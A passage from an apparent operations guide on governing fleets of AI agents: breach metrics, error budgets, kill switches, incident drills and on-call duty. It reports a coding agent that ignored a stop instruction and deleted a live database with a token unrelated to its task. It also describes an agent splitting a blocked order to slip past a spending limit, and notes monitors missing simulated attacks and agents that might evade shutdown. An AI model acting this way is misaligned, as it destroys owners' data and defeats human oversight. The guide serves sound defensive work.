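FMCSA oversees about 764,000 interstate carriers and cannot investigate them all, so it uses the Safety Measurement System to decide which need attention. The current version, in force since May 2026, sorts violations and crashes from the past 24 months into seven categories. In each category, a carrier gets a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst, and an alert if the percentile reaches the threshold.

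| Category | Example | Alert threshold for most carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | Speeding, texting | 65% |
| Crash indicator | Past crashes, by number and severity | 65% |
| Hours of service | Driving for more than 11 hours | 65% |
| Vehicle maintenance | Brakes that do not work | 80% |
| Controlled substances and alcohol | Possession of drugs or alcohol | 80% |
| Hazardous materials | Leaking containers | 80% |
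| Driver fitness | No valid licence | 80% |

Thresholds are lower in the categories most closely linked to crashes. In most categories, they are also lower for carriers of passengers or hazardous materials, because these carriers' crashes tend to do more harm.

Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10. FMCSA multiplies it by three if the violation is less than six months old, by two if it is between six and 12 months old, and by one if it is older. For hours of service, it then divides the total by the number of inspections, weighted by age in the same way. Suppose inspectors checked a carrier's drivers twice in the past six months, once eight months ago and once 18 months ago. They found violations with severity weights of 7 last month, 5 eight months ago and 1 eighteen months ago:

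(7 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 32 / 9 ≈ 3.6

FMCSA ranks this carrier only against others with three to ten inspections, since rates from small samples vary more. It gives no hours-of-service percentile to a carrier with fewer than three inspections.

The scores predict crashes to some extent. In a 2014 test, FMCSA found that carriers with an alert in at least one category later had a 79% higher crash rate than active carriers with no alerts.

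FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) describes a planned simpler version of the system, which reduces the severity weights to 1 or 2 and combines 959 violations into 116 groups. The agency's analysis showed that recording whether a violation had occurred mattered more than giving it a customised weight. Several trade associations objected that the new scale would blur the difference between minor and serious violations. In the agency's data, however, carriers identified by the new version had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. Their crash rate was also 10% higher than that of carriers identified by the current version. The new version also moves drug and alcohol violations into the unsafe driving category, because they were too rare to identify dangerous carriers on their own. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still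 listed the overhaul as pending.

For the distributor's safety officer, a plain count of breaches in a few broad categories is probably more useful than an elaborate severity score.

### What carries over to agents

Most of the safety manager's tools have a rough equivalent for agents.

| Truck fleet | Agent fleet | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Driver qualification file | Register entry with test results | A new model makes old test results unreliable |
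| Hours-of-service limits | Cap on the length of a run | An agent does not need sleep |
| Roadside inspection | Random sample of traces | The officer can inspect a task after it has finished |
| In-cab recorder | Trace | The trace also holds the instructions the agent received |
| Coaching | Changed permissions, tools or instructions | One change can correct every copy |
| Crashes per million miles | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Tasks vary much more than miles |
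| Loss of licence | Loss of permissions | The agent has nothing to lose |

Agents do not get tired, so working-hours limits have no direct counterpart for them. However, Reid and colleagues note that an agent can lose important context or drift from its task as an interaction grows longer. The officer can cap the number of steps in a run but has to find the right cap by testing, because sleep research does not apply to agents.

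Drivers who could lose their licence and their living have a strong reason to be careful. Suspending an agent protects customers but does not deter the agent, so the consequences have to fall on its owner, who can make changes. For example, the officer could refuse an owner's requests for new permissions until the owner completes any overdue fixes.

Safety rates for agents need a denominator other than miles, and tasks are the easiest to count. But one task may involve a single note on an invoice and another may involve 20 orders. For agents that do very different work, a better denominator is consequential actions, those that spend money, reach outsiders or change records that staff cannot easily restore. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks. Agent A takes 1,000 consequential actions and commits two breaches, while agent B takes 10,000 and commits five. B's breach rate is two and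 a half times A's per task, but only a quarter of A's per consequential action.

The denominator should also depend on how people found the breaches. FMCSA divides hours-of-service violations by the number of inspections, because inspectors can find them only by inspecting. It divides speeding and similar violations by the size of the fleet, adjusted for mileage, because these often prompt the inspection. At the distributor, the officer should likewise divide breaches found in a random sample by the number of traces in that sample, and breaches found through alerts by the number of tasks the monitor covered.

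The federal percentiles are harder to copy because the distributor has no pool of similar companies to compare itself with. Definitions of an AI incident also differ too much for one to form easily. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions include near misses and others do not. The distributor is better off comparing its fleet with a fixed target and with its own past results.

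### Copies that fail together

The biggest difference between a fleet of AI agents and a fleet of 300 truck drivers is that agents sharing a model can all fail in the same hour, whereas if one driver falls asleep, the other 299 keep driving.

Suppose 100 of the distributor's agents run on one model and each has a 2% chance of failing in any week. If they fail independently, about two fail in an average week, and ten almost never fail in the same week. If instead every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, no agent fails in 98% of weeks, and all 100 fail in the other 2%. The long-run average is still two a week. But the chance of a year without any failure is 0.98^52, or 35%, so the directors could easily see a year with no failures just before a week in which every agent fails.

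Using a second model to check an agent's work helps less than it might seem, because a checker that makes the same mistake as the agent will approve the work. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The officer can use the model field in the register to estimate how much damage a shared fault could do. If all 100 agents use the same model and carry out 20,000 tasks a week, they complete about 119 an hour, so about 360 tasks could go wrong if a fault takes three hours to contain. Splitting the work evenly between two models would halve that number but double the number of models to test and re-approve. This may be worth the effort for the customer-service agent and others in the high tier. The same calculation applies to a shared tool or database, which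 can make agents fail together even when they use different models.

One advantage of shared faults is that engineers can fix a faulty tool once for every agent that uses it, whereas a safety manager has to coach drivers one at a time.

### The measures

Eight measures are enough for a company of the distributor's size. The results below are for an invented 13-week quarter in which the fleet carried out 780,000 tasks.

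| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | Breaches ÷ tasks × 10,000 | 390 breaches: 5 |
| Incident rate | Incidents ÷ tasks × 10,000 | 6 incidents: 0.08 |
| Near misses reported | Staff reports of near misses ÷ tasks × 10,000 | 78 reports: 1 |
| Time to detect | From the agent's first harmful action until someone who can act knows about it | Median 33 minutes, longest 3 days |
| Time to contain | From the agent's first harmful action until it can do no more harm | Median 70 minutes, longest 3 days |
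| Live owners | Agents whose named owner still has the job and has confirmed the register entry in the past 90 days ÷ all registered agents | 285 of 300: 95% |
| Gates passing audit | Approval gates where reviewers refused enough planted requests ÷ gates audited | 14 of 20: 70% |
| Overdue fixes | Fixes past their deadline ÷ all open fixes | 9 of 45: 20% |

The last three measures can get worse before anything has gone wrong, which gives the officer time to act. If six of 20 approval gates fail their audit, the company has a problem even in a quarter without incidents.

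The median and the longest case are more useful than the average for the two times. Suppose the distributor detected five of its incidents after 4, 11, 25, 40 and 190 minutes, and the sixth after three days. The average is nearly 13 hours, which isn't close to any of the six.

The company also needs a rule for counting repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many as an open problem. If the 200 bad emails in the earlier example contained other customers' details, the distributor could record 200 breaches and one incident. The breach rate then shows how many tasks went wrong, and the incident count shows how many separate problems the company had to solve.

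### The error budget

The officer still has to decide how many breaches are too many. Site reliability engineers answer a similar question with an error budget, a method Google popularized. The engineers and developers agree in advance on a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the budget. While some of it is left, the developers may release new features. Once it is gone, they may release only fixes until the service is back within its target. Because the target is already set, the two sides do not have to argue about every release.

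At the distributor, a target of 99.9% of tasks without a breach gives a weekly budget of:

60,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 60 breaches

With 30 breaches a week, the fleet uses half its budget. If it used the whole budget, the officer would stop approving new agents, new tools and wider permissions, and engineers would work on the causes of the breaches. Some breaches go undetected, so the officer should compare the budget with an estimate of all breaches. The monitor with tiered thresholds catches 24 of the 30, and counting only those would suggest that the fleet had used 40% of its budget.

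One budget for the whole fleet can hide serious problems. In the earlier example, the high-tier agents carry out 6,000 tasks a week and commit 20 of the 30 breaches. With a target of 99.9%, their share of the budget would be six breaches, so they commit more than three times what their share allows. The other agents commit only ten, against a share of 54. The officer should therefore give each tier its own budget, and perhaps set a stricter target for the high tier.

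A budget also counts all breaches equally, although leaking a payroll file is far worse than ordering too many gloves. For the most severe incidents, the budget should be zero, so that a single one stops changes to the agents concerned. Owners should not see the budget as permission to break rules. The budget exists because the company would miss a target of no breaches in the first week, and staff would soon ignore the target or hide breaches to meet it.

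Because copies fail together, the officer also has to watch how quickly the fleet is using up its weekly budget for breaches. If a fault made every reply from the customer-service agent a breach, at about 30 an hour, that agent alone would use up the fleet's weekly budget in two hours. The fleet normally has about one breach every five or six hours, so six in one hour would almost never happen by chance and is a sensible threshold for an urgent alert.

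### Why ten incidents may be no worse than six

If the distributor has six incidents in one quarter and ten in the next, the increase is not good evidence that the fleet has become more dangerous, though the directors will probably conclude that it has.

When incidents are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average is λ incidents a quarter, the probability of exactly *k* is:

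λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

An observed count of six incidents gives a 95% range of about 2 to 13 for the true average. The lower limit is 2.2 because six or more incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time at that average, and the upper limit is 13.1 because six or fewer would be equally rare.

| Events counted | 95% range for the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
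| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 390 | 352 to 431 |

Chance alone could easily produce a rise from six incidents in one quarter to ten in the next. If the fleet had not changed, 16 incidents would split between two quarters at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. After a quarter with six incidents, the next would need about 17 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Falls can also be due to chance, so a drop from six to two does not prove that a new control works.

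Collecting more data helps, but it takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the incident rate, the distributor would need about 23 incidents from before the change. At six incidents a quarter, that means nearly a year of records before the change and an equally long period after it. By then, the provider would probably have replaced the model.

Breaches are common enough to give a faster answer. If breaches were independent, a rise from 390 in one quarter to 450 in the next would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But if each cause produced ten breaches, the 390 breaches would be only 39 independent events. The 95% confidence interval would widen from 352–431 to about 280–530, and a rise to 450 could easily be chance. The officer should therefore count separate causes as well as breaches.

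The ten incidents are still worth examining. If seven of them began with the same supplier's tool, the officer has found a problem to fix, whatever has happened to the rate.

### Whether small breaches predict large ones

Using breaches to measure safety assumes that they are related to serious incidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and reported in 1931 that for every major injury at work, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones.

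Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there in 2005 killed 15 workers. Such rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are a poor guide to whether a tank will overflow.

The trucking data partly supports Heinrich's followers, since carriers with more violations later have more crashes. But the link depends on the kind of violation. In the 2014 test, FMCSA found that six of its seven categories identified carriers with a crash rate above the national average, and that unsafe driving, hours of service and past crashes had the strongest links. These results cover all crashes, most of which are not disasters. They also do not prove that preventing a minor violation prevents a crash, since poor management may cause both.

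A reasonable test for agents is whether the small breach got past a control that is also meant to stop a large one. If the reordering agent places a $6,000 order without approval, the same gap might let through a $600,000 order. The officer should treat that breach as a warning even if the company needed the goods. When a customer-service agent breaks the rule on how to address customers, the breach is no such warning about data leaks. Reducing those breaches from 20 a week to five would improve the breach rate without reducing the worst risks.

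### Gaming and under-reporting

People judged by a safety measure find ways to improve their scores without improving safety. Trucking regulators have seen most of the tricks that agents' owners might try.

Some trucking companies with bad records close and reopen under another name. Federal rules forbid these "reincarnated" carriers, and under the eCFR, officials may look for "substantial continuity" between the old company and the new one. An owner at the distributor could do the same by retiring a troublesome agent and registering an almost identical one the next day. The officer should attach the record to the agent's purpose and owner as well as its register number. Breaches under an old model are weaker evidence about the new one, but they should stay on file.

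Companies can also inflate the denominator. Carriers report their own mileage, and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned FMCSA that the agency's new formula could encourage them to overstate it. Similarly, an owner who splits each task into five would cut the agent's breach rate per task by up to 80% without preventing any breaches. The officer's team can prevent this by defining what counts as a task and counting tasks from the system's logs.

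The easiest way to make a breach rate look better is to look for fewer breaches. Trucking companies complain that carriers get worse scores if they operate in states with stricter enforcement. Similarly, an agent with a sensitive monitor appears to have more breaches than one with a poor monitor. If the distributor improved its monitor from catching 50% of breaches to catching 90%, the weekly count would rise from 15 to 27 even if the agents behaved the same. Every report of the breach rate should therefore include the monitor's estimated catch rate. Switching off an agent's logging should count as a serious breach even the first time, as tampering with a truck's recorder does.

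Owners also have an interest in calling an incident a mere breach or blaming it on someone else. If a supplier sends a wrong price list and the reordering agent overpays, the owner may say that nobody at the distributor could have prevented it, even though a limit on price changes would have stopped the order. Someone outside the owner's department should apply the severity threshold and decide which incidents were preventable. The published total should still include those judged unpreventable, labelled as such. Owners need a fair way to object to these decisions. Carriers can ask states to correct their safety data, and since October 2026 every state has had to meet deadlines and give detailed reasons for refusing, as FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026) reports.

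Under-reporting by staff is harder to detect. Staff reports matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but there is no widely adopted system for doing this for AI. At the distributor, a clerk who stops a bad order may see no point in reporting it, particularly if the agent belongs to her own manager.

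The form for reporting a near miss should take less than a minute, and the company should promise not to punish anyone for an honest report. It should not set a target for the number of near misses, since a low target discourages reports and a high one produces trivial ones. Bonuses should not depend on a low number of incidents either. They could depend on overdue fixes and audit results, which are harder to improve by not reporting problems.

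The officer can check whether staff are still reporting problems by counting how many they reported out of those that the monitor found and employees must also have noticed. If staff reported 12 of 20 such problems in one quarter and 4 of 20 in the next, the drop would probably not be due to chance. A fall in reported near misses over the same period would then be a bad sign.

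## Stopping an agent

In the distributor's sample quarter, half of the incidents took longer than 70 minutes to contain. Companies that want a faster response often ask for a "kill switch". In *Why Organisations Need Effective AI Kill Switch Solutions*, Hemingway (2026) considers the term misleading and recommends keeping stop controls outside the agent's reasoning. A typed "stop" is only another instruction, which the agent may not follow. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

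### The steps of a stop

A full stop takes six steps, because each of the first five leaves something running or some damage in place.

| Step | What it stops at the distributor | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new tasks | The reordering agent gets no more work | The current run, which may last 40 minutes |
| Block chosen tools | Orders to suppliers | The agent's other tools, including email |
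| Revoke credentials | Access through the agent's own account | Any other key the agent has found, and requests that other systems have already accepted |
| End running processes | The loop of model replies and tool requests | Sub-agents on other machines, and tonight's scheduled run |
| Halt sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Helpers and future runs | Everything the agents have already done |
| Reverse what they did | Orders that suppliers will still cancel, and wrong records | Emails that customers have read |

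Blocking a single tool can make matters worse if the agent looks for another way to finish the task. The reordering agent did this when it split a blocked $12,000 order into three. It is safer to block every tool that can change something, so that the agent can only read.

Some systems check a credential only when a session opens, so a session may continue after IT has revoked the credential. If several agents share a key, revoking it stops all of them, which is another reason to give each agent its own account. Ending an agent's process may not stop the agent either, because companies often run software that restarts any program that crashes, including agents. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, may run under separate accounts, and the safety officer can find them quickly only if the register lists them.

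The order of the steps depends on what the agent is doing. If it is sending one customer's details to another, IT should revoke its credentials before dealing with its processes. If an analyst only finds its orders odd, pausing new tasks causes little disruption and keeps its trace and memory intact for someone to read.

A stop can also be narrow or broad. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that broader stops may cause more collateral damage. It suggests asking which mechanism will halt the incident with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. The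 supplier may control the mechanism for an agent inside purchased software, so the register needs the supplier's emergency number.

### What breaks when an agent disappears

Suppose the reordering agent records 4,000 boxes of gloves as "on order" and then sends the order to the supplier. If someone stops the agent between the two actions, the stock database will show an order that the supplier never received. The customer-service agent reads the database and promises customers a delivery date. If the reordering agent instead sends the order before recording it, a stop in between leaves the supplier with an order that isn't in the database, and the agent may place it again after a restart.

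Engineers can reduce both problems. The agent first records each order as "pending", so that a buyer can find any orders it left unfinished. Each order also gets a unique reference number, and the ordering system refuses a second order with the same number. Engineers should also check whether a stopped agent leaves records locked, which would prevent clerks from taking over its work.

The number of tasks that a stop interrupts is the rate at which tasks start multiplied by how long they last. The distributor's fleet starts about 357 tasks an hour. If each lasts ten minutes on average:

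357 × 10/60 ≈ 60 tasks

Stopping the whole fleet would therefore leave about 60 tasks half done, and someone would have to check each one before a restart.

Someone outside the company may also stop an agent. Feldgoise and colleagues note that US policymakers have proposed mandatory AI kill switches, and that some proposals would let government officials order their use. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need a plan for one. If the distributor lost a model that 100 of its agents use, people would have to do 20,000 more tasks a week, which at ten minutes each is full-time work for more than 80 staff. Each register entry names someone to take over by hand, but the same buyer may be the fallback for a dozen agents. The officer should add up the hours of manual work and decide in advance which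 work can wait.

### The PocketOS case

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system.

By Crane's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds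 and also erased its backups.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports differ on the date of the incident. A news article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives 24 April. Crane's post supports 24 April, since it mentions a Railway announcement on 23 April, "the day before our incident".

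They also differ on how long the disruption lasted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, "30+ hours" is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. The outage may therefore have lasted less than 30 hours, although the disruption lasted longer. Recovery took two days, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and reports that the data came back apparently in full.

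Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two technical points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the delete command made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

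PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back. Another customer had deleted a volume the same way on 13 April and asked for help in a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee replied that the command caused "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick by most companies' standards, but the deletion took only about nine seconds. A faster response would hardly have helped, because every step of a stop except the last prevents an agent's next action, and here the first action did all the damage. Only a token without permission to delete, or a way to undo the deletion, could have limited the loss.

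Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for commands sent by software. This gives customers two days to notice a mistake instead of nine seconds. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

The distributor can apply the lesson to each action its agents may take. If an action could do all its harm before anyone could react, and staff could not undo that harm, no agent should have permission to take it. The company should also keep its backups under a separate account that no agent can reach. With a backup every night, the worst loss would be a day's records, or about 8,600 tasks, instead of three months' worth.

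### Knight Capital and the trading rules

On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault in ordinary software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one server, which still had a defective program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting that switched this program on. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders. It made four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

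Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order and did not appear on the monitoring screen.

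If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

An automatic limit would therefore have stopped the orders within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this system.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old program on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff should likewise stop an agent before they try to repair or reverse anything, since going back to an earlier version is itself a change that can fail.

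Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The 2010 rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if it looks erroneous or duplicated. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

Under the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and must know which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each one. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. At that limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it on again.

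The distributor can copy most of this for spending, emails and deletions, because software can count them. But a count would not catch a single email containing another customer's bank details. A monitor or a person has to recognise that kind of harm, which takes longer. The kill function also cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, which is the same limit PocketOS ran into. Knight still had to sell or buy back everything it had traded.

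### How many companies can stop an agent

In the December 2026 survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, EconoTimes reports. But fewer than half of chief executives said their organisations could shut an agent down immediately if something went wrong, according to International Business Times. The chief executives may know less about their companies' controls than the managers who run them, or the managers may be too optimistic. Revoking access is also easier than a full shutdown.

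In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, which Cequence Security sponsored, just 32.2% said their automated controls would notice an agent exceeding its scope and stop it in a matter of minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work (Infosecurity Magazine, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This is a harder test than EY's question because it includes noticing the problem. A company that could shut down an agent immediately would still need hours if it learned of the problem from a customer, as seven of the 202 organisations said they most often did.

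The survey also suggests that many stops are incomplete. About 30% of agent pilots had ended or been paused indefinitely, but many of the agents in those pilots still had their credentials and access to live systems.

The ability to reverse an agent's actions is about as rare as the ability to contain them quickly. Enterprise DNA, a company that builds agent workflows for businesses, reports that only 30% of organisations in an Economist Enterprise survey had robust, tested ways to roll back harmful actions. The survey covered 804 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, supported the research and benefits if companies worry about rollback. This is still the most useful of the three questions because it covers only tested methods, and a company that has never tried to restore its data does not know whether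 it can.

### Stop rules fixed in advance

Knight's staff had to decide what to do while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. The distributor can make most such decisions in advance and record them in a short table that staff can read quickly at any hour.

| Evidence | Who stops what | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sees an agent doing something wrong | The employee pauses its new tasks | The owner, after reading the trace |
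| An agent reaches a cap on spending, emails or deletions | Software blocks the tool | The owner and an analyst together |
| A second serious alert about a high-tier agent within an hour | The person on call revokes its credentials, unless the alerts prove false within 15 minutes | The safety officer |
| An agent uses a credential that belongs to someone else | Software revokes both credentials at once | The safety officer and IT security |
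| Six breaches in an hour from agents with the same model or tool | The person on call stops them all | The safety officer, in stages |

The safety officer may stop any agent without its owner's consent. Owners can stop their own agents, but after a serious breach they should not decide alone to restart them, because their backlog of work could lead them to do so too soon.

The third rule follows OpenAI's approach. After its agents compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI told responders to pause an agent's activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. Without such a rule, an unsure responder would probably leave the agent running. In severe cases, OpenAI aims to shut agents down automatically.

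Before a restart, the owner should be able to name the cause of the problem and show a test in which the repair works. Someone must also have dealt with every half-finished task. A high-tier agent then restarts the way it first launched, with 5% of its work and a person checking the results.

### The cost of false stops

If a stop costs *C* and would prevent harm of *H* when the alert is real, it is worth making whenever the probability *p* that the alert is real satisfies:

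*p* × *H* > *C*

Pausing the customer-service agent for an hour leaves 30 enquiries for staff. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, that costs $200. If a real fault would send 30 customers someone else's details in that hour, at an assumed cost of $500 each, the loss would be $15,000. The pause is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1.3% chance that the alert is real. An alert from the monitor whose alerts were 96% false would have a 4% chance of being real, which is enough to justify a pause.

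But this is true only when the harm is continuing. Most breaches are over by the time the alert arrives, so a pause prevents nothing. With tiered thresholds, the monitor raises 60 false alerts a week about high-tier agents, and an hour's pause for each alert would cost around $12,000 a week in total if every pause cost as much as this one. Owners would soon demand a less sensitive monitor. The distributor's rule therefore requires a second alert within the hour before a pause, unless the first one shows that harm is under way.

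Nobody should be blamed for stopping an agent in good faith when it turns out nothing was wrong. An employee who has received a complaint about a false stop will hesitate the next time, and during a real leak, five more emails go out for every ten minutes of hesitation.

### Drills

A drill measures whether the stop works and how long it takes. At the distributor, engineers could create a fake supplier whose orders and emails go nowhere, then have the reordering agent start ordering from it one evening without warning the person on call. A first drill might go like this:

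| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent places its first false order |
| 6 | The monitor raises an alert |
| 15 | The person on call opens it |
| 21 | The person on call decides to stop the agent |
| 24 | IT revokes the agent's credentials, and the orders end |
| 41 | An engineer notices that a sub-agent is still emailing the fake supplier from another account |
| 44 | IT closes that account |

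The time to contain is 44 minutes. The most important finding is that the register did not list the sub-agent's account. Someone who watched only the orders would have missed this and recorded 24 minutes. Correcting the register could save up to 20 minutes, compared with six for a quicker decision.

At the end of the drill, staff should confirm that the old credentials no longer work, and the next morning they should check that the nightly schedule did not restart the agent. Staff also need to practise recovery. Once a quarter, engineers could restore the previous night's backup to a test system, record how long it takes and have a buyer confirm that the previous day's orders are there.

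A few successful drills prove little about reliability. By the same method as the rule of three, five successes in a row are consistent with a stop that fails up to 45% of the time. Drills are useful mainly for finding faults, so each one should test a different agent at a different hour.

### Whether kill switches work

Smith (2026) argues in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that containment is still viable, although the kill switch no longer is. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

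A stop switch can limit many failures, but some happen too fast for a person to react, which is the best argument against relying on one. PocketOS lost its database in less time than it takes to read an alert. Other failures are slower. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time for a person to act. The customer-service agent sends an email every two minutes, so stopping it after ten minutes would spare most of the customers a fault could reach in a day.

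Nadella's standard is therefore right as a minimum, since a company that cannot interrupt an agent has to let a slow failure run to the end. But being able to interrupt an agent does not make it safe to trust with a command that destroys data in seconds. Meeting the standard also takes more engineering than it might seem, because stopping an agent mid-task can cause damage unless the tasks are built to survive interruption.

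A capable agent might avoid being stopped, and this objection is harder to answer. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Someone also has to notice a problem before they can stop the agent. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. MuleSoft promises that its kill order works even if an agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim.

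These tests used attacks designed to be hard to detect. The distributor's stops are more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as a forgotten schedule, a shared key or a supplier who does not answer the phone at night. Drills can find all of these problems, but they cannot show what an agent would do if it were trying to stay running, which is one more reason not to give it the most destructive permissions.

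## On-call duty, incident response and review

A rule that gives the person on call 15 minutes to stop an agent works only if someone answers the phone, even at three in the morning. Companies that run large online services have dealt with this problem for decades, and the distributor can adopt most of their arrangements.

### The site reliability engineer

When site reliability engineers are on call, they have to respond to urgent alerts within an agreed time. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's book on the job, gives typical limits of five minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The time depends on how long the service may be down. A service that must work 99.99% of the time has only about 13 minutes of downtime to spare in a quarter:

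90 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.0001 ≈ 13 minutes

The on-call response time for an agent should depend on how much harm the agent could do before someone acts. The distributor's customer-service agent answers an enquiry every two minutes, so a fault would affect two or three customers in five minutes and 15 in half an hour. A reasonable response target is five minutes for high-tier agents and 30 minutes for the rest.

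Google limits on-call work so that engineers can sustain it. They spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. Many teams have two people on call at once, for instance a primary and a secondary who takes the alerts the primary misses. Covering both roles takes 104 person-weeks a year, and each engineer can be on call for at most 13 weeks, so such a team needs at least eight people. Google also found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the repair and the write-up, so it allows no more than two in a 12-hour shift.

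The distributor's monitor uses tiered thresholds and raises 78 alerts a week about high-tier agents, or five to six per 12-hour shift. Waking someone for each would wear people out, especially since 60 of the 78 are false alarms. Only alerts that call for immediate action should ring a phone, such as a second serious alert within an hour or an agent reaching its spending cap. The others can wait for an analyst in the morning.

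Real incidents are rare enough to cause the opposite problem, since six in a quarter is only one in every 30 shifts. Google worries that people who are seldom on call lose touch with the systems they look after. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls it a waste of time to keep engineers on call if they consistently get less than one event per shift. By that standard, the distributor should not have a separate rota for agents. It would do better to send urgent agent alerts to the IT staff already on call for its website, with the safety officer as backup, and to keep everyone in practice with drills.

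IT staff may object if one badly built agent keeps waking them. Google's engineers can, in extreme cases, "give back the pager", leaving a system's developers to handle its alerts until it meets an agreed standard. The distributor could likewise send such an agent's alerts to its owner, who would then have a strong reason to get it repaired.

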